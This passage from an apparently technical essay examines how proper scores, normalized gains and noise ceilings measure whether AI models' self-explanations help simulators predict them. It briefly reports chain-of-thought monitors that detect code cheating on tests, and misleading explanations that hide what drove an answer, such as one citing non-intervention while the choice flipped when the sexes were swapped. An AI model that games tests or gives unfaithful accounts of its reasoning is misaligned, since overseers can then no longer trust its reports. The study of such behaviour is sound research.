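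| Covered but answered | 110 | −0.71 | −78 |
| Not covered but refused | 10 | −3.00 | −30 |
| Not covered and answered | 790 | 0.13 | 106 |

The simulator's savings on requests that the chatbot simply answers, as everyone expected it to, amount to more than half of the net gain of 193 bits. Accuracy does not rise when a predictor becomes surer of something that was already likely.

A result in Gneiting and Raftery's report explains why the order reverses. Let *G*(*q*) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief *q* expects. A score is proper if *G* is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and strictly proper if the graph also has no straight stretches. An explanation replaces one belief with several that average to it. For example, A replaces 10% with 45% for a fifth of the requests and 1.25% for the rest. If the graph of *G* is curved between those points, the average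 of *G* rises. For accuracy, *G* is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, and its graph is a V whose two straight lines meet at 50%. All of A's forecasts lie on the left-hand line, so the average stays the same. B moves 20 requests to the other line, so its accuracy rises.

The log and Brier scores can also rank explanations differently. Explanation C, for example, picks out 500 requests the chatbot never refuses, so all 100 refusals fall among the other 500. It saves 0.108 bits, more than B, but lowers the Brier loss by only 0.010, less than B. This is because log loss rewards lowering a forecast from 10% to zero much more than the Brier score does. Each proper score corresponds to a different weighting of the decisions the forecasts might inform, so neither ranking is correct for every purpose.

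### What a fall in log loss consists of

The simulator in the example knows all the rates exactly. Real simulators don't, and their mistakes affect the information gain as well. Let *X* be whatever the simulator can use without the explanation, *Z* what the explanation adds, and *Y* the explained model's output. For the chatbot, *X* is only the base rate, and *Z* is whether the explanation covers the request. Let π be the true probabilities, *p*₀ the simulator's forecast without the explanation and *p*₁ its forecast with it. For each test case, the fall in log loss is

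$$\log\frac{p_1(Y|X,Z)}{p_0(Y|X)}=\log\frac{\pi(Y|X,Z)}{\pi(Y|X)}-\log\frac{\pi(Y|X,Z)}{p_1(Y|X,Z)}+\log\frac{\pi(Y|X)}{p_0(Y|X)},$$

because the true probabilities on the right cancel. Averaging over all cases gives

$$\text{information gain}=\underbrace{I(Y;Z\,|\,X)}_{\text{information}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(\pi(\cdot|X,Z)\,\|\,p_1)}_{\text{error with explanation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(\pi(\cdot|X)\,\|\,p_0)}_{\text{error without explanation}}.$$

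*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the *conditional mutual information* between the explanation and the output, given *X*. It equals the drop in log loss from reading the explanation for a forecaster whose probabilities are correct both before and after. The two errors are KL divergences between the true probabilities and the simulator's forecasts, so neither can be negative.

An explanation therefore earns credit for correcting a badly calibrated simulator. Suppose a simulator assigns every request a 50% chance of refusal. Its log loss is 1 bit per request, of which 0.531 bits is error. The explanation "I refuse one request in ten" removes all of that error, so its information gain is 0.531 bits, nearly three times that of A, although it doesn't help the simulator distinguish one request from another. If the same simulator learns all the rates from A, the gain is 0.724 bits, of which only 0.193 is information.

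An explanation may deserve credit for conveying the base rate, since someone who had badly misjudged a chatbot is better off knowing how rarely it refuses. A tester who wants to measure only the information an explanation gives about particular cases can remove this credit as with accuracy, by giving forecasters the base rate before their first forecast.

A simulator can also overinterpret an explanation, which lowers the information gain even though the explanation supplies the same information. According to A, the chatbot "tends to refuse" a certain kind of request, and the true refusal rate is 45%. If the simulator predicts 45%, the information gain is 0.193 bits. If it takes the phrase to mean 80%, the gain falls to 0.107 bits. If it takes it to mean 95%, the gain is −0.091 bits, and the simulator would have done better without the explanation.

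This could easily happen with human readers. The StrategyQA volunteers, whose confidence rose far more than their accuracy, were right 63.4% of the time with explanations. Their confidence ratings were not probabilities, so we can't compute their log loss. But a forecaster with the same accuracy who was 95% sure of every answer would lose 1.63 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for someone who always said 50%.

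Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a closely related formula for *monitors*, LLMs that read a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict some property of its output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests. They compute the forecast without the reasoning by averaging the monitor's forecasts over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Averaging cannot increase the error, so the error without the reasoning is never larger than the error with it, and the gain never exceeds the mutual information. This is not guaranteed when a tester simply asks the simulator for one forecast with the explanation and one without. Computing the baseline by averaging would guarantee it, but the simulator would then have to read many possible explanations for every input.

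### From bits to accuracy

Most readers have a better feel for accuracy than for bits. Anwar and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two for an ideal observer, who knows the true probabilities and always predicts the most likely output. Such an observer's accuracy is the average of the largest probability, so the gain in accuracy satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\text{gain}&=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y\pi(y|X,Z)-\max_y\pi(y|X)\right]\\&\le\mathbb{E}\sum_y\left|\pi(y|X,Z)-\pi(y|X)\right|\\&\le\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2D(\pi(\cdot|X,Z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|X))}\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\,|\,X)}.\end{aligned}$$

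The second line holds because the largest probability can't rise by more than the total change in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality then limits that total change in terms of the KL divergence. The last step holds because the average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of the numbers' average. The information has to be in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

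For A, 0.193 bits is 0.134 nats, so accuracy can't rise by more than 0.52. For B, the limit is 0.31. The actual gains are 0 and 0.02. The bound is twice as large as it needs to be, because the probability of one output can rise only by as much as the others fall, which is at most half of the total change. Halving the bound gives 0.26 and 0.15, still far above the actual gains. The bound is mainly useful for explanations that carry little information. An explanation with 0.001 bits can't raise an ideal observer's accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, or 2 with the halved bound.

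The bound does not apply to simulators that start with the wrong probabilities, such as the random guesser whose accuracy rose by 0.40 after reading "I almost never refuse".

Anwar and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to calculate how many bits a given accuracy requires. If a model's two outputs are equally common, an observer needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% thus requires over three times as many bits as going from 50%, which is chance, to 70%.

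When the chatbot refuses only one request in ten, an explanation must supply at least 0.067 bits to reach an accuracy of 0.92. B reaches it with 0.069, barely more than the minimum. A supplies nearly three times as much information but doesn't raise accuracy at all. An explanation that picked out 58 requests, 55 of which the chatbot refused, would supply about as much information as A, 0.19 bits, and raise accuracy to 0.952. The number of bits therefore limits how much accuracy can rise, but is a poor guide to how much it will.

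### Studies that score explanations this way

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) is an early benchmark built around a proper score. Its yes/no questions cover twelve topics, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and requests for misinformation. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a simulator can't predict the model's answers just by knowing the facts. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill the blanks in the test questions never appear in the training questions.

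Mills and colleagues tested explanations of two small LLMs, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. For each question, they recorded the probability that the explained model gave to "yes". The simulator, GPT-4, had to forecast this probability for a new question. It was given the ten most similar training questions with the explained model's probabilities, either alone or with explanations, but no explanation for the new question.

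The score was the KL divergence between the model's probability and GPT-4's forecast. This equals the expected log loss minus the entropy of the model's answer. No explanation can change that entropy, so any fall in the divergence is an equal fall in expected log loss.

None of the four kinds of explanation helped reliably. The explanations were similar questions with clearly different answers, reasons written by the model itself, and two kinds of lists of the words that most influenced the model. The average divergence without explanations was 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 for Vicuna. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for Flan-Alpaca and from 0.08 to 0.10 for Vicuna. The most notable improvement was on questions that test for flattery, where showing similar questions with different answers lowered Flan-Alpaca's divergence from 0.19 to 0.15.

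GPT-4 could use explanations when they were good. When Mills and colleagues replaced the LLM with a simple five-input formula, giving GPT-4 a vague description of the formula lowered the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. Ten human predictors also did no better overall with the LLMs' explanations than without them, although some explanations helped them with the hiring questions. The LLMs' explanations probably contained little that GPT-4 could not already infer from the ten examples. Both LLMs are small and date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the explanations of current LLMs.

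A few bad forecasts can greatly affect the average divergence. When GPT-4 read Vicuna's written reasons, the divergence on questions about the model's awareness of its own situation rose from 0.12 to 0.27, but the average absolute difference between forecast and probability stayed at 0.12. The rise therefore probably came from a few confident errors. This topic also accounts for most of the apparent harm from Vicuna's reasons across the benchmark. Without it, the average divergence would be about 0.08 whether or not GPT-4 read them.

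Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, used differences in log loss to estimate how much an explanation reveals about a label. Each item in their dataset is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They turned each explanation into a list of about a thousand or more numbers and trained a predictor to guess the label from it. They then trained a second predictor on random noise. Their estimate is the second predictor's log loss minus the first's.

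Zhu and Rudzicz note that the result can be higher or lower than the true mutual information. As the decomposition above shows, errors by the predictor that reads explanations lower the estimate, and errors by the one that reads noise raise it. Their figures are also hard to treat as a measure of explanation quality. They produced the written explanations by giving ChatGPT the two sentences and the correct label and asking it to continue from "because", so an explanation could score well by repeating the label. Neither predictor saw the two sentences, so an explanation also got credit for information that any reader of the sentences would already have.

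A third use of log loss is *surprisal scoring*, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed for features inside LLMs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In this method, an LLM predicts the text itself. If a feature is correctly described as "text related to banking", a reader who expects text about banking should be less surprised by an excerpt that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues measured the log probability that an LLM gave to each excerpt after reading the description, then subtracted the log probability of the same excerpt after an uninformative description, "Various unrelated sentences". They did this for 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't.

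The final score in surprisal scoring is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen active excerpt has a higher difference than a randomly chosen inactive one. Although surprisal scoring starts from log loss, this final score measures only how well the description separates the two groups, not how much information it provides. A description that saved 0.01 bits on every active excerpt and nothing on the others would get a perfect score of 1, the same as one that saved 10 bits.

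Surprisal scoring also agreed poorly with human judgment. Across 81 descriptions, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues think surprisal scoring could be improved. Part of the gap may also come from the ratings, because the top rating was for descriptions that fit the activity of particular tokens. Fuzzing tests for that fit, while surprisal scoring mainly tests whether the description fits the excerpt as a whole.

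Another method from Paulo and colleagues uses log probabilities in its final score. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes than by the text that activates them, so the researchers artificially strengthened a feature while the model was writing and had an LLM read the result. The score is the average increase in the log probability that the LLM assigns to the feature's description, compared with when it reads text the model wrote normally. Real features scored higher than random ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some of them may have looked inexplicable only because fuzzing ignores their effects on the model's output.

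### Getting probabilities from a simulator

Many automated tests don't collect probabilities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, prompts an LLM to return 1 for each excerpt that fits a feature's description and 0 for each that doesn't. The score is again the AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy if the verdicts are only ones and zeros.

To compute log loss, a tester can get probabilities from an LLM in two main ways. The first is to take the probabilities the LLM assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and rescale them to add up to 1. Mills and colleagues did this with the explained models, counting variants such as "Yes" and "yes" together. This works less well for a simulator that reasons before it answers, because its reasoning may already have led to one answer. The second is to ask the LLM to state a probability. Mills and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which reasoned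 step by step before giving a number between 0 and 1.

Surprisal scoring also requires a model that gives the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies. Paulo and colleagues, who used the open model Llama 3.1 70B, point out that providers of the leading closed models did not offer these probabilities.

Log loss is infinite when a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 turns out wrong, so testers who use it usually need *clipping*. They choose a small limit, such as 1%, and treat lower forecasts as 1% and forecasts above 99% as 99%. The clipped score is still proper, since an honest report remains among the best, but it is no longer strictly proper, because all forecasts below the limit score the same. Mixing each forecast with a little of the base rate would also prevent infinite losses, but a simulator could then improve its expected score by exaggerating its forecasts to cancel out the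 mixing.

The limit can greatly affect the result. Suppose the chatbot answers one of the 20 requests that, according to B, it always refuses. With a limit of 1%, this error adds 6.6 bits to the total loss, or 0.007 bits per request over a thousand requests. With a limit of one in a million, it adds 0.020 bits per request, more than a quarter of B's gain. Testers should therefore set the limit before they see the results, use the same one with and without explanations, and report it.

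### How many test cases

Log loss needs fairly large test sets because a few cases can dominate the average. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random and the simulator forecasts as described, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.046 bits for A's gain of 0.193 and ±0.029 bits for B's gain of 0.069. With 100 requests, the margins grow to about ±0.145 and ±0.093, so B's gain would be indistinguishable from zero. There would also be a 13% chance that B covered none of the requests.

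These margins assume that the tester scores the same requests with and without the explanation and averages the differences. Using separate sets of requests would widen A's margin from ±0.046 to ±0.074 bits, and the tester would need about 2.6 times as many requests to bring it back down. When the explained model's own probabilities are available, as in ALMANACS, scoring forecasts against them also removes the random variation in which output the model gives.

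Small samples cause a different problem if the tester estimates the refusal rates from the same requests used for scoring. Even a meaningless explanation will seem to sort the requests into groups with slightly different rates. With two groups and 1,000 requests, this adds less than 0.001 bits to the measured gain on average. With 50 groups it adds about 0.035 bits, half of B's gain. The tester can avoid this by estimating the rates on one set of requests and scoring the forecasts on another.

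## Ceilings and normalized gains

How much an explanation can raise a score depends partly on factors other than the explanation. If a simulator already predicts 95% of a model's outputs correctly, an explanation can add at most five percentage points. If the model answers partly at random, even someone who understood it perfectly would mispredict some outputs. And if the model almost always gives the same output, a forecaster already has little uncertainty, so no explanation can save many bits.

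LLM simulators often know the task well, which commonly leaves explanations little room to improve their accuracy. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains from explanations where a classifier had to tell similar emotions apart, such as anger and annoyance. Simulators without explanations did worse there than on the other datasets, so they had more room to improve. However, explanations don't always help when there is room to improve. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators nearly always gave the true label, with or without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test reviews wrong, so the simulators' accuracy at predicting its labels must have stayed near 50%.

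### Dividing by the room left

Mayne and colleagues allow for the simulator's starting point by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG is the net reduction in the simulator's errors from reading an explanation, as a share of the errors it makes without the explanation. It is 1 if no errors remain, 0 if there are as many as before, and negative if there are more. For the chatbot, explanation B cuts the errors per thousand requests from 100 to 80, so its NSG is 0.2. Explanation A leaves them at 100, so its NSG is 0.

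The seven datasets of Mayne and colleagues cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In both rounds, the simulator received the first case of a pair, the explained model's answer to it, and the second case. An LLM that edits cases can produce impossible ones, such as a patient in her thirties whose menopause came after 40, so both cases came from existing datasets except in the moral dilemmas.

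The five simulators' average accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% across the 18 models without explanations, and from 70% to 82% with them. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the corresponding NSGs ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. NSG rose steadily with model size within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no such trend.

Normalizing can change the order of two models. Explanations by Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.1 points and those by Gemini 3 Flash by 7.8. Flash nevertheless has the higher NSG, 30.8% against 28.4%, because the simulators made fewer errors about it to begin with. (Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.)

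NSG varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the simulators' predictions less accurate. The simulators made about 30% more errors on the dilemmas after reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations than before.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations work better than another model's by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each of five families. NSG was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. It was higher with the models' own explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which don't reason first,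 had an advantage too.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't learn from their answers. But the advantage is small. The substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the originals' NSG, so most of the benefit probably comes from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

They also counted *highly misleading* explanations, meaning those after which all five simulators predicted the wrong output. The share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

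Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models hide their biases, although such cases might suggest it. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in race, sex or age. Differences that did raise the risk were in features that plainly matter to the task. In the breast cancer task, for example, a difference in radiotherapy made a highly misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely.

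### Outputs that nobody can predict

If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, nobody can predict its answer with more than 70% accuracy. To find this limit, the *noise ceiling*, Mayne and colleagues asked two of the explained models the same questions many times. They then calculated the score of an *oracle*, an imaginary simulator that always predicts the model's most likely answer to each question.

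For Qwen3-32B, the oracle's NSG would be 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, it would be 91.0%, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains only a minority of the errors that remained after the simulators read the explanations, but it does affect the comparison between the two models. Although their measured NSGs are almost equal, Qwen's explanations produced 46% of the possible improvement and Gemma's produced 38%.

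These figures imply that the oracle would be wrong on about 6.4% of Qwen's outputs and 2.6% of Gemma's. When a model gives its less likely answer, five simulators with a perfect understanding of the model will all predict the other answer, and the explanation will count as highly misleading. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 7.4% for Qwen3-32B and 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Chance could account for most of Qwen's rate but less than half of Gemma's.

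The chatbot's noise ceiling could be no higher than the simulator's accuracy without an explanation. Suppose that A is the whole truth and B is false, so that the chatbot randomly refuses 45% of the requests A covers and 1.25% of the others. Even an oracle would always predict an answer and be right 90% of the time, the same as the simulator without an explanation. No explanation could then have a positive NSG, even though A would be perfect. A would still save 0.193 of the original 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.276 bits would be due to chance.

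A fully honest explanation by a partly random model would mention the randomness, but Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did. Mentioning it would improve a simulator's expected log loss but not their accuracy. If the model says "yes" 70% of the time, a simulator who forecasts 70% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.35 bits for one who forecasts 95% because of a confident explanation.

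Testers can also raise the noise ceiling by predicting rates instead of single outputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an LLM agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, edit the prompts, and compare 30 responses to each version. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma misdescribed the output in only one of 30.

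The simulator had to judge whether an edit like this would change how often the behaviour occurred. Karvonen and colleagues kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15, so that random variation in the sampled responses would rarely affect the correct answer.

On this cleaner test, five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the models' ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne's results. A verdict on a patient's record depends on a few listed features, while an odd mistake in an open-ended conversation can have causes that the model doesn't recognize.

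After the researchers trained the models to explain their behaviour, the explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. Using NSG doesn't remove this difference, because dividing a gain by a positive number never changes its sign.

### Does normalizing work?

If NSG fully corrected for the simulator's starting point, weak and strong simulators would produce the same NSG for the same explanations. Mayne and colleagues list each simulator's accuracy, averaged over the explained models, and the last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

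| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

Qwen3-32B's gain is 2.5 times that of Gemini 3 Flash. Normalizing removes only part of this difference, as Qwen3-32B's NSG is still 1.5 times as high. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each made about 19,700 predictions, while the others each made about 122,000.

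A likely reason is that strong simulators already avoid the easy errors, so more of their remaining errors are on outputs that are random or hard to predict from any explanation. Randomness alone would explain the gap between Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Flash only if about 11% of outputs were unpredictable. That is well above the 6.4% and 2.6% implied for the two models with known noise ceilings, although smaller models may be noisier.

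The simulators agreed fairly well about which models explain themselves best, with a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). NSG is therefore more useful for ranking models within one study than for comparing scores across studies that used different simulators.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the explained model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different answer 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Explanations also roughly halved this error rate for the other two weaker simulators, and cut it by about a third for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

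Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations, and it does help users. But "I usually give the same answer to similar cases" might have had much the same effect, just as "I almost never refuse" helps someone who doesn't know the chatbot's base rate. Qwen3-32B's rate of false alarms fell by 18.4 points, while its overall accuracy rose by only 11.9 points. If the explained models kept their answers in more than 65% of pairs, Qwen3-32B must have become worse at predicting actual changes. A tester can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with and without a change.

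The choice of baseline also affects which models show the largest gains. In a separate test on the Qwen 3 family, Mayne and colleagues removed the first case and the model's answer to it from the baseline, so the simulator initially saw only the second case. Adding the explanation together with that answer still helped with every model, but the gain was now largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which has the lowest NSG under the usual baseline. This model gives almost the same answer to everything, so a simulator learns a lot from seeing one answer and little more from the explanation.

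### The share of entropy removed

Information gain also has a ceiling, because log loss can't fall below zero. An explanation can't save more bits than the simulator was losing without it. For a simulator that predicts from the base rate alone, the ceiling is the entropy of the output. A perfect explanation of a chatbot that refuses 1% of requests saves 0.081 bits, less than half of what A saves when the chatbot refuses 10%. Dividing the information gain by the entropy gives the *share of entropy removed*, which is 100% for a perfect explanation at either refusal rate.

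| | Gain in accuracy | NSG | Information gain (bits) | Share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 0% | 0.193 | 41% |
| Explanation B | 0.02 | 20% | 0.069 | 15% |

Both normalized scores rank the explanations in the same order as the scores they come from. This always happens when two explanations have the same baseline, because the tester divides both by the same number. A therefore still gets no credit under accuracy after normalizing.

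Normalizing matters when base rates differ. Suppose the chatbot's refusal rate changes, but A still covers 90% of refused requests and 12.2% of answered ones.

| Refusal rate | NSG of A | Information gain (bits) | Share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 0.497 | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.193 | 41% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.022 | 28% |

From the top row to the bottom, the information gain falls by more than 95% and NSG falls from 78% to zero, but the share of entropy removed falls by just under half. The share is therefore much easier to compare across models than raw bits, though it still depends on the base rate.

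Log loss can also measure progress after accuracy reaches its ceiling. Suppose a simulator predicts every output in a test correctly, with 90% confidence each time. Its accuracy is 100%, and NSG is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. If an explanation then raises the simulator's confidence to 99%, log loss falls from 0.152 to 0.014 bits per case. The simulator's odds on the correct output rise from 9:1 to 99:1, which matters to anyone for whom an unexpected output would be a serious problem.

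However, the extra confidence improves the average score only if the simulator is wrong less than about 4% of the time. A wrong forecast scores 3.32 bits lower at 99% confidence than at 90%, while a right one scores only 0.14 bits higher.

### Small denominators

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a simulator predicts 95 of 100 outputs without explanations and 96 with them, NSG is 20%. One more lucky guess with explanations would make it 40%, and one fewer would make it zero. If the simulator started at 70, one guess would move NSG by only about three percentage points. Mayne and colleagues warn of this problem but largely avoid it, because they have 7,000 pairs and their baselines are below 75%.

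Smaller studies estimate NSG less precisely. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make a model's answers fit its explanations in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They delete the parts of a question that the explanation doesn't credit for the answer, then ask the model again. On 100 questions where a planted hint had changed the answer of Qwen3.5-9B, this raised NSG from −0.08 to 0.21. But the 95% interval around 0.21 runs from 0 to 0.47, so the new explanations may remove almost half of the simulator's errors or none. With Gemma 4 12B and 86 questions, NSG rose from −0.19 to 0.125, with an interval from 0 to 0.33.

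Negative values can distort an average of NSGs. NSG can't exceed 1, but if explanations lower a simulator's accuracy from 95% to 80%, NSG is −3. One such dataset would cancel out three on which the explanations removed every error. Mayne and colleagues prevent this by averaging the accuracies first and then dividing once.

### What forecasters learned about skill scores

Weather forecasters have divided by a baseline in this way for decades. Their *skill score*, as Gneiting and Raftery define it, is

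$$\text{skill}=\frac{S_{\text{forecast}}-S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{optimal}}-S_{\text{reference}}},$$

where the reference is a simple forecast such as the long-run frequency of rain. NSG is the skill score for accuracy, with the simulator's predictions without the explanation as the reference. The share of entropy removed is the skill score for log loss, with the base rate as the reference.

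Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against the whole practice. He first objects that the denominator ignores the noise ceiling, because it is based on a perfect forecast, which is usually impossible. He also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. In one of his examples, two forecasters are equally good, so the skill score of one relative to the other should be zero. But its expected value is −2/(*N* − 2) for *N* forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred.

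His last objection is that the ratio loses the meaning of the original units. A saving of 0.193 bits means that a simulator gave the actual outcome about 14% more probability with A than without it, on a geometric average, compared with about 5% more for B. Readers can't recover these figures from "41%" and "15%" without also knowing the entropy. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores.

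Taking a ratio can also make a proper score improper, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores generally have this problem. Suppose a simulator gives each request that A covers a 45% chance of refusal, and a tester scores it on those requests. The score is one minus the ratio of the simulator's Brier loss to that of a fixed 10% forecast. With a single test request, the fixed forecast loses 0.81 if the chatbot refuses and 0.01 if it answers. The tester therefore divides the simulator's loss by a number 81 times smaller when the chatbot answers, so a forecast that is too high is penalized far more than one that is too low.

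The simulator then maximizes its expected score by reporting 1%, although its actual estimate is 45%. If the tester adds up the losses over ten such requests before dividing, the best report is 36%, and over a hundred it is 44%. Murphy proved in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The distortion is therefore serious mainly when a tester computes a ratio for each case or small group of cases and then averages the ratios.

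The cause is a denominator that depends on the outcomes in the test. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the Brier skill score stays proper if the base rate in the denominator comes from other data, because the tester then divides by a constant. The same holds for log loss. A tester who wants to report the share of entropy removed can estimate the chatbot's refusal rate on separate requests, compute the entropy from that rate, and divide the information gain by it regardless of the test outcomes.

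## Informative for whom: ideal and limited observers

In the chatbot example, explanation A saves 0.193 bits per request for a simulator who knows nothing about a request except whether A covers it. Real simulators can usually read the request themselves, which leads to a puzzle:

1. An explainer computes the explanation of an answer from the input and the output.
2. The observer already has the input and the output.
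3. An ideal observer draws every conclusion that the available facts support, at no cost and without mistakes.

These premises seem to imply that an ideal observer could work out everything in an explanation before reading it, so even a good explanation should have zero information gain. But some explanations do help people and LLMs predict a model, so at least one of the premises must be false for these observers.

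### Why an ideal observer gains nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the conclusion for an observer who wants to predict some unknown fact *s*, such as whether a patient has a disease. Let *x* be the input, *y* the model's output and *z* the explanation. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s\mid x,y,z)=p(s\mid x,y)\times\frac{p(z\mid x,y,s)}{p(z\mid x,y)}.$$

If the explainer computes *z* from *x* and *y* alone, the probability of *z* given *x* and *y* does not depend on *s*. The fraction therefore equals 1, so the observer's forecast and log loss do not change.

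Guo and colleagues' own proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. A *garbling* of a signal is anything produced from the signal alone, possibly with random noise added. Blackwell showed that an ideal observer never does better with a garbling than with the original signal, whatever the payoffs. An explanation of this kind is a garbling of the input and output, so it can't help an ideal observer who already has both, whether the score is log loss, accuracy or anything else.

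For example, suppose explanation A covers the requests that both name a drug and ask for a dose. The counts below match the earlier ones for A but split the 800 requests that A doesn't cover into three groups.

| Request | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Names a drug and asks for a dose | 200 | 90 |
| Only names a drug | 100 | 8 |
| Only asks for a dose | 100 | 2 |
| Neither | 600 | 0 |

An observer who knows only the base rate has a loss of 0.469 bits per request. Learning whether A covers each request lowers that loss by 0.193 bits, to 0.276. An observer who knows the rates in the table and reads the requests has a loss of only 0.253 bits, because the table also separates the last three groups. Learning whether A covers a request does not lower this second observer's loss any further.

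The same reasoning applies to the model's output. A risk score that a model computes from an X-ray is a garbling of the X-ray, so an ideal observer who has seen the X-ray would learn nothing more about the patient from the score. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people such scores or explanations must be assuming that those people are not ideal observers.

The ideal observer also knows exactly how inputs, outputs, explanations and *s* are related. Real observers may not know the explained model, or may lack the computing power to use what they know.

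### An observer who does not know the model

Suppose the bank's model rejects either everyone with high debts or everyone without a steady job, and the observer thinks the two rules equally likely. The model rejects a woman who has high debts and no steady job. Both rules lead to this decision, so the observer still can't tell which one the model follows. The observer therefore thinks the model would be equally likely to approve or reject her if she paid off her debts, which is one bit of uncertainty.

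Now an explainer that can inspect the model reports that her debts were the reason. If such reports are right nine times in ten, the observer's forecast of approval rises to 90%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. The explanation supplies 0.531 bits, even to an observer who reasons perfectly. The puzzle's first premise is false here, because the explainer used the model as well as its input and output.

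If the explainer had seen only the application and the rejection, it could have done no better than guess at random between the two reasons. Its report might have sounded just as convincing, but an ideal observer would have gained zero bits from it.

This helps to interpret Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations from another model work almost as well as a model's own. The other model has no access to the model being explained, so an ideal observer could learn from its explanations only to the extent that LLMs resemble one another. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from helping the simulators think about the case, or from traits that LLMs share.

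An explanation also becomes less informative as the observer learns more about the model. If the observer had already seen the bank approve someone with low debts and no steady job, that decision would have eliminated the rule about jobs, and the report about the woman's debts would have added no information. The ten examples the simulator received in ALMANACS may have had a similar effect.

### An observer with limited computing power

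Even an observer who knows the model's rule may be unable to apply it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in a code that anyone could break with enough computing power. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, even though someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

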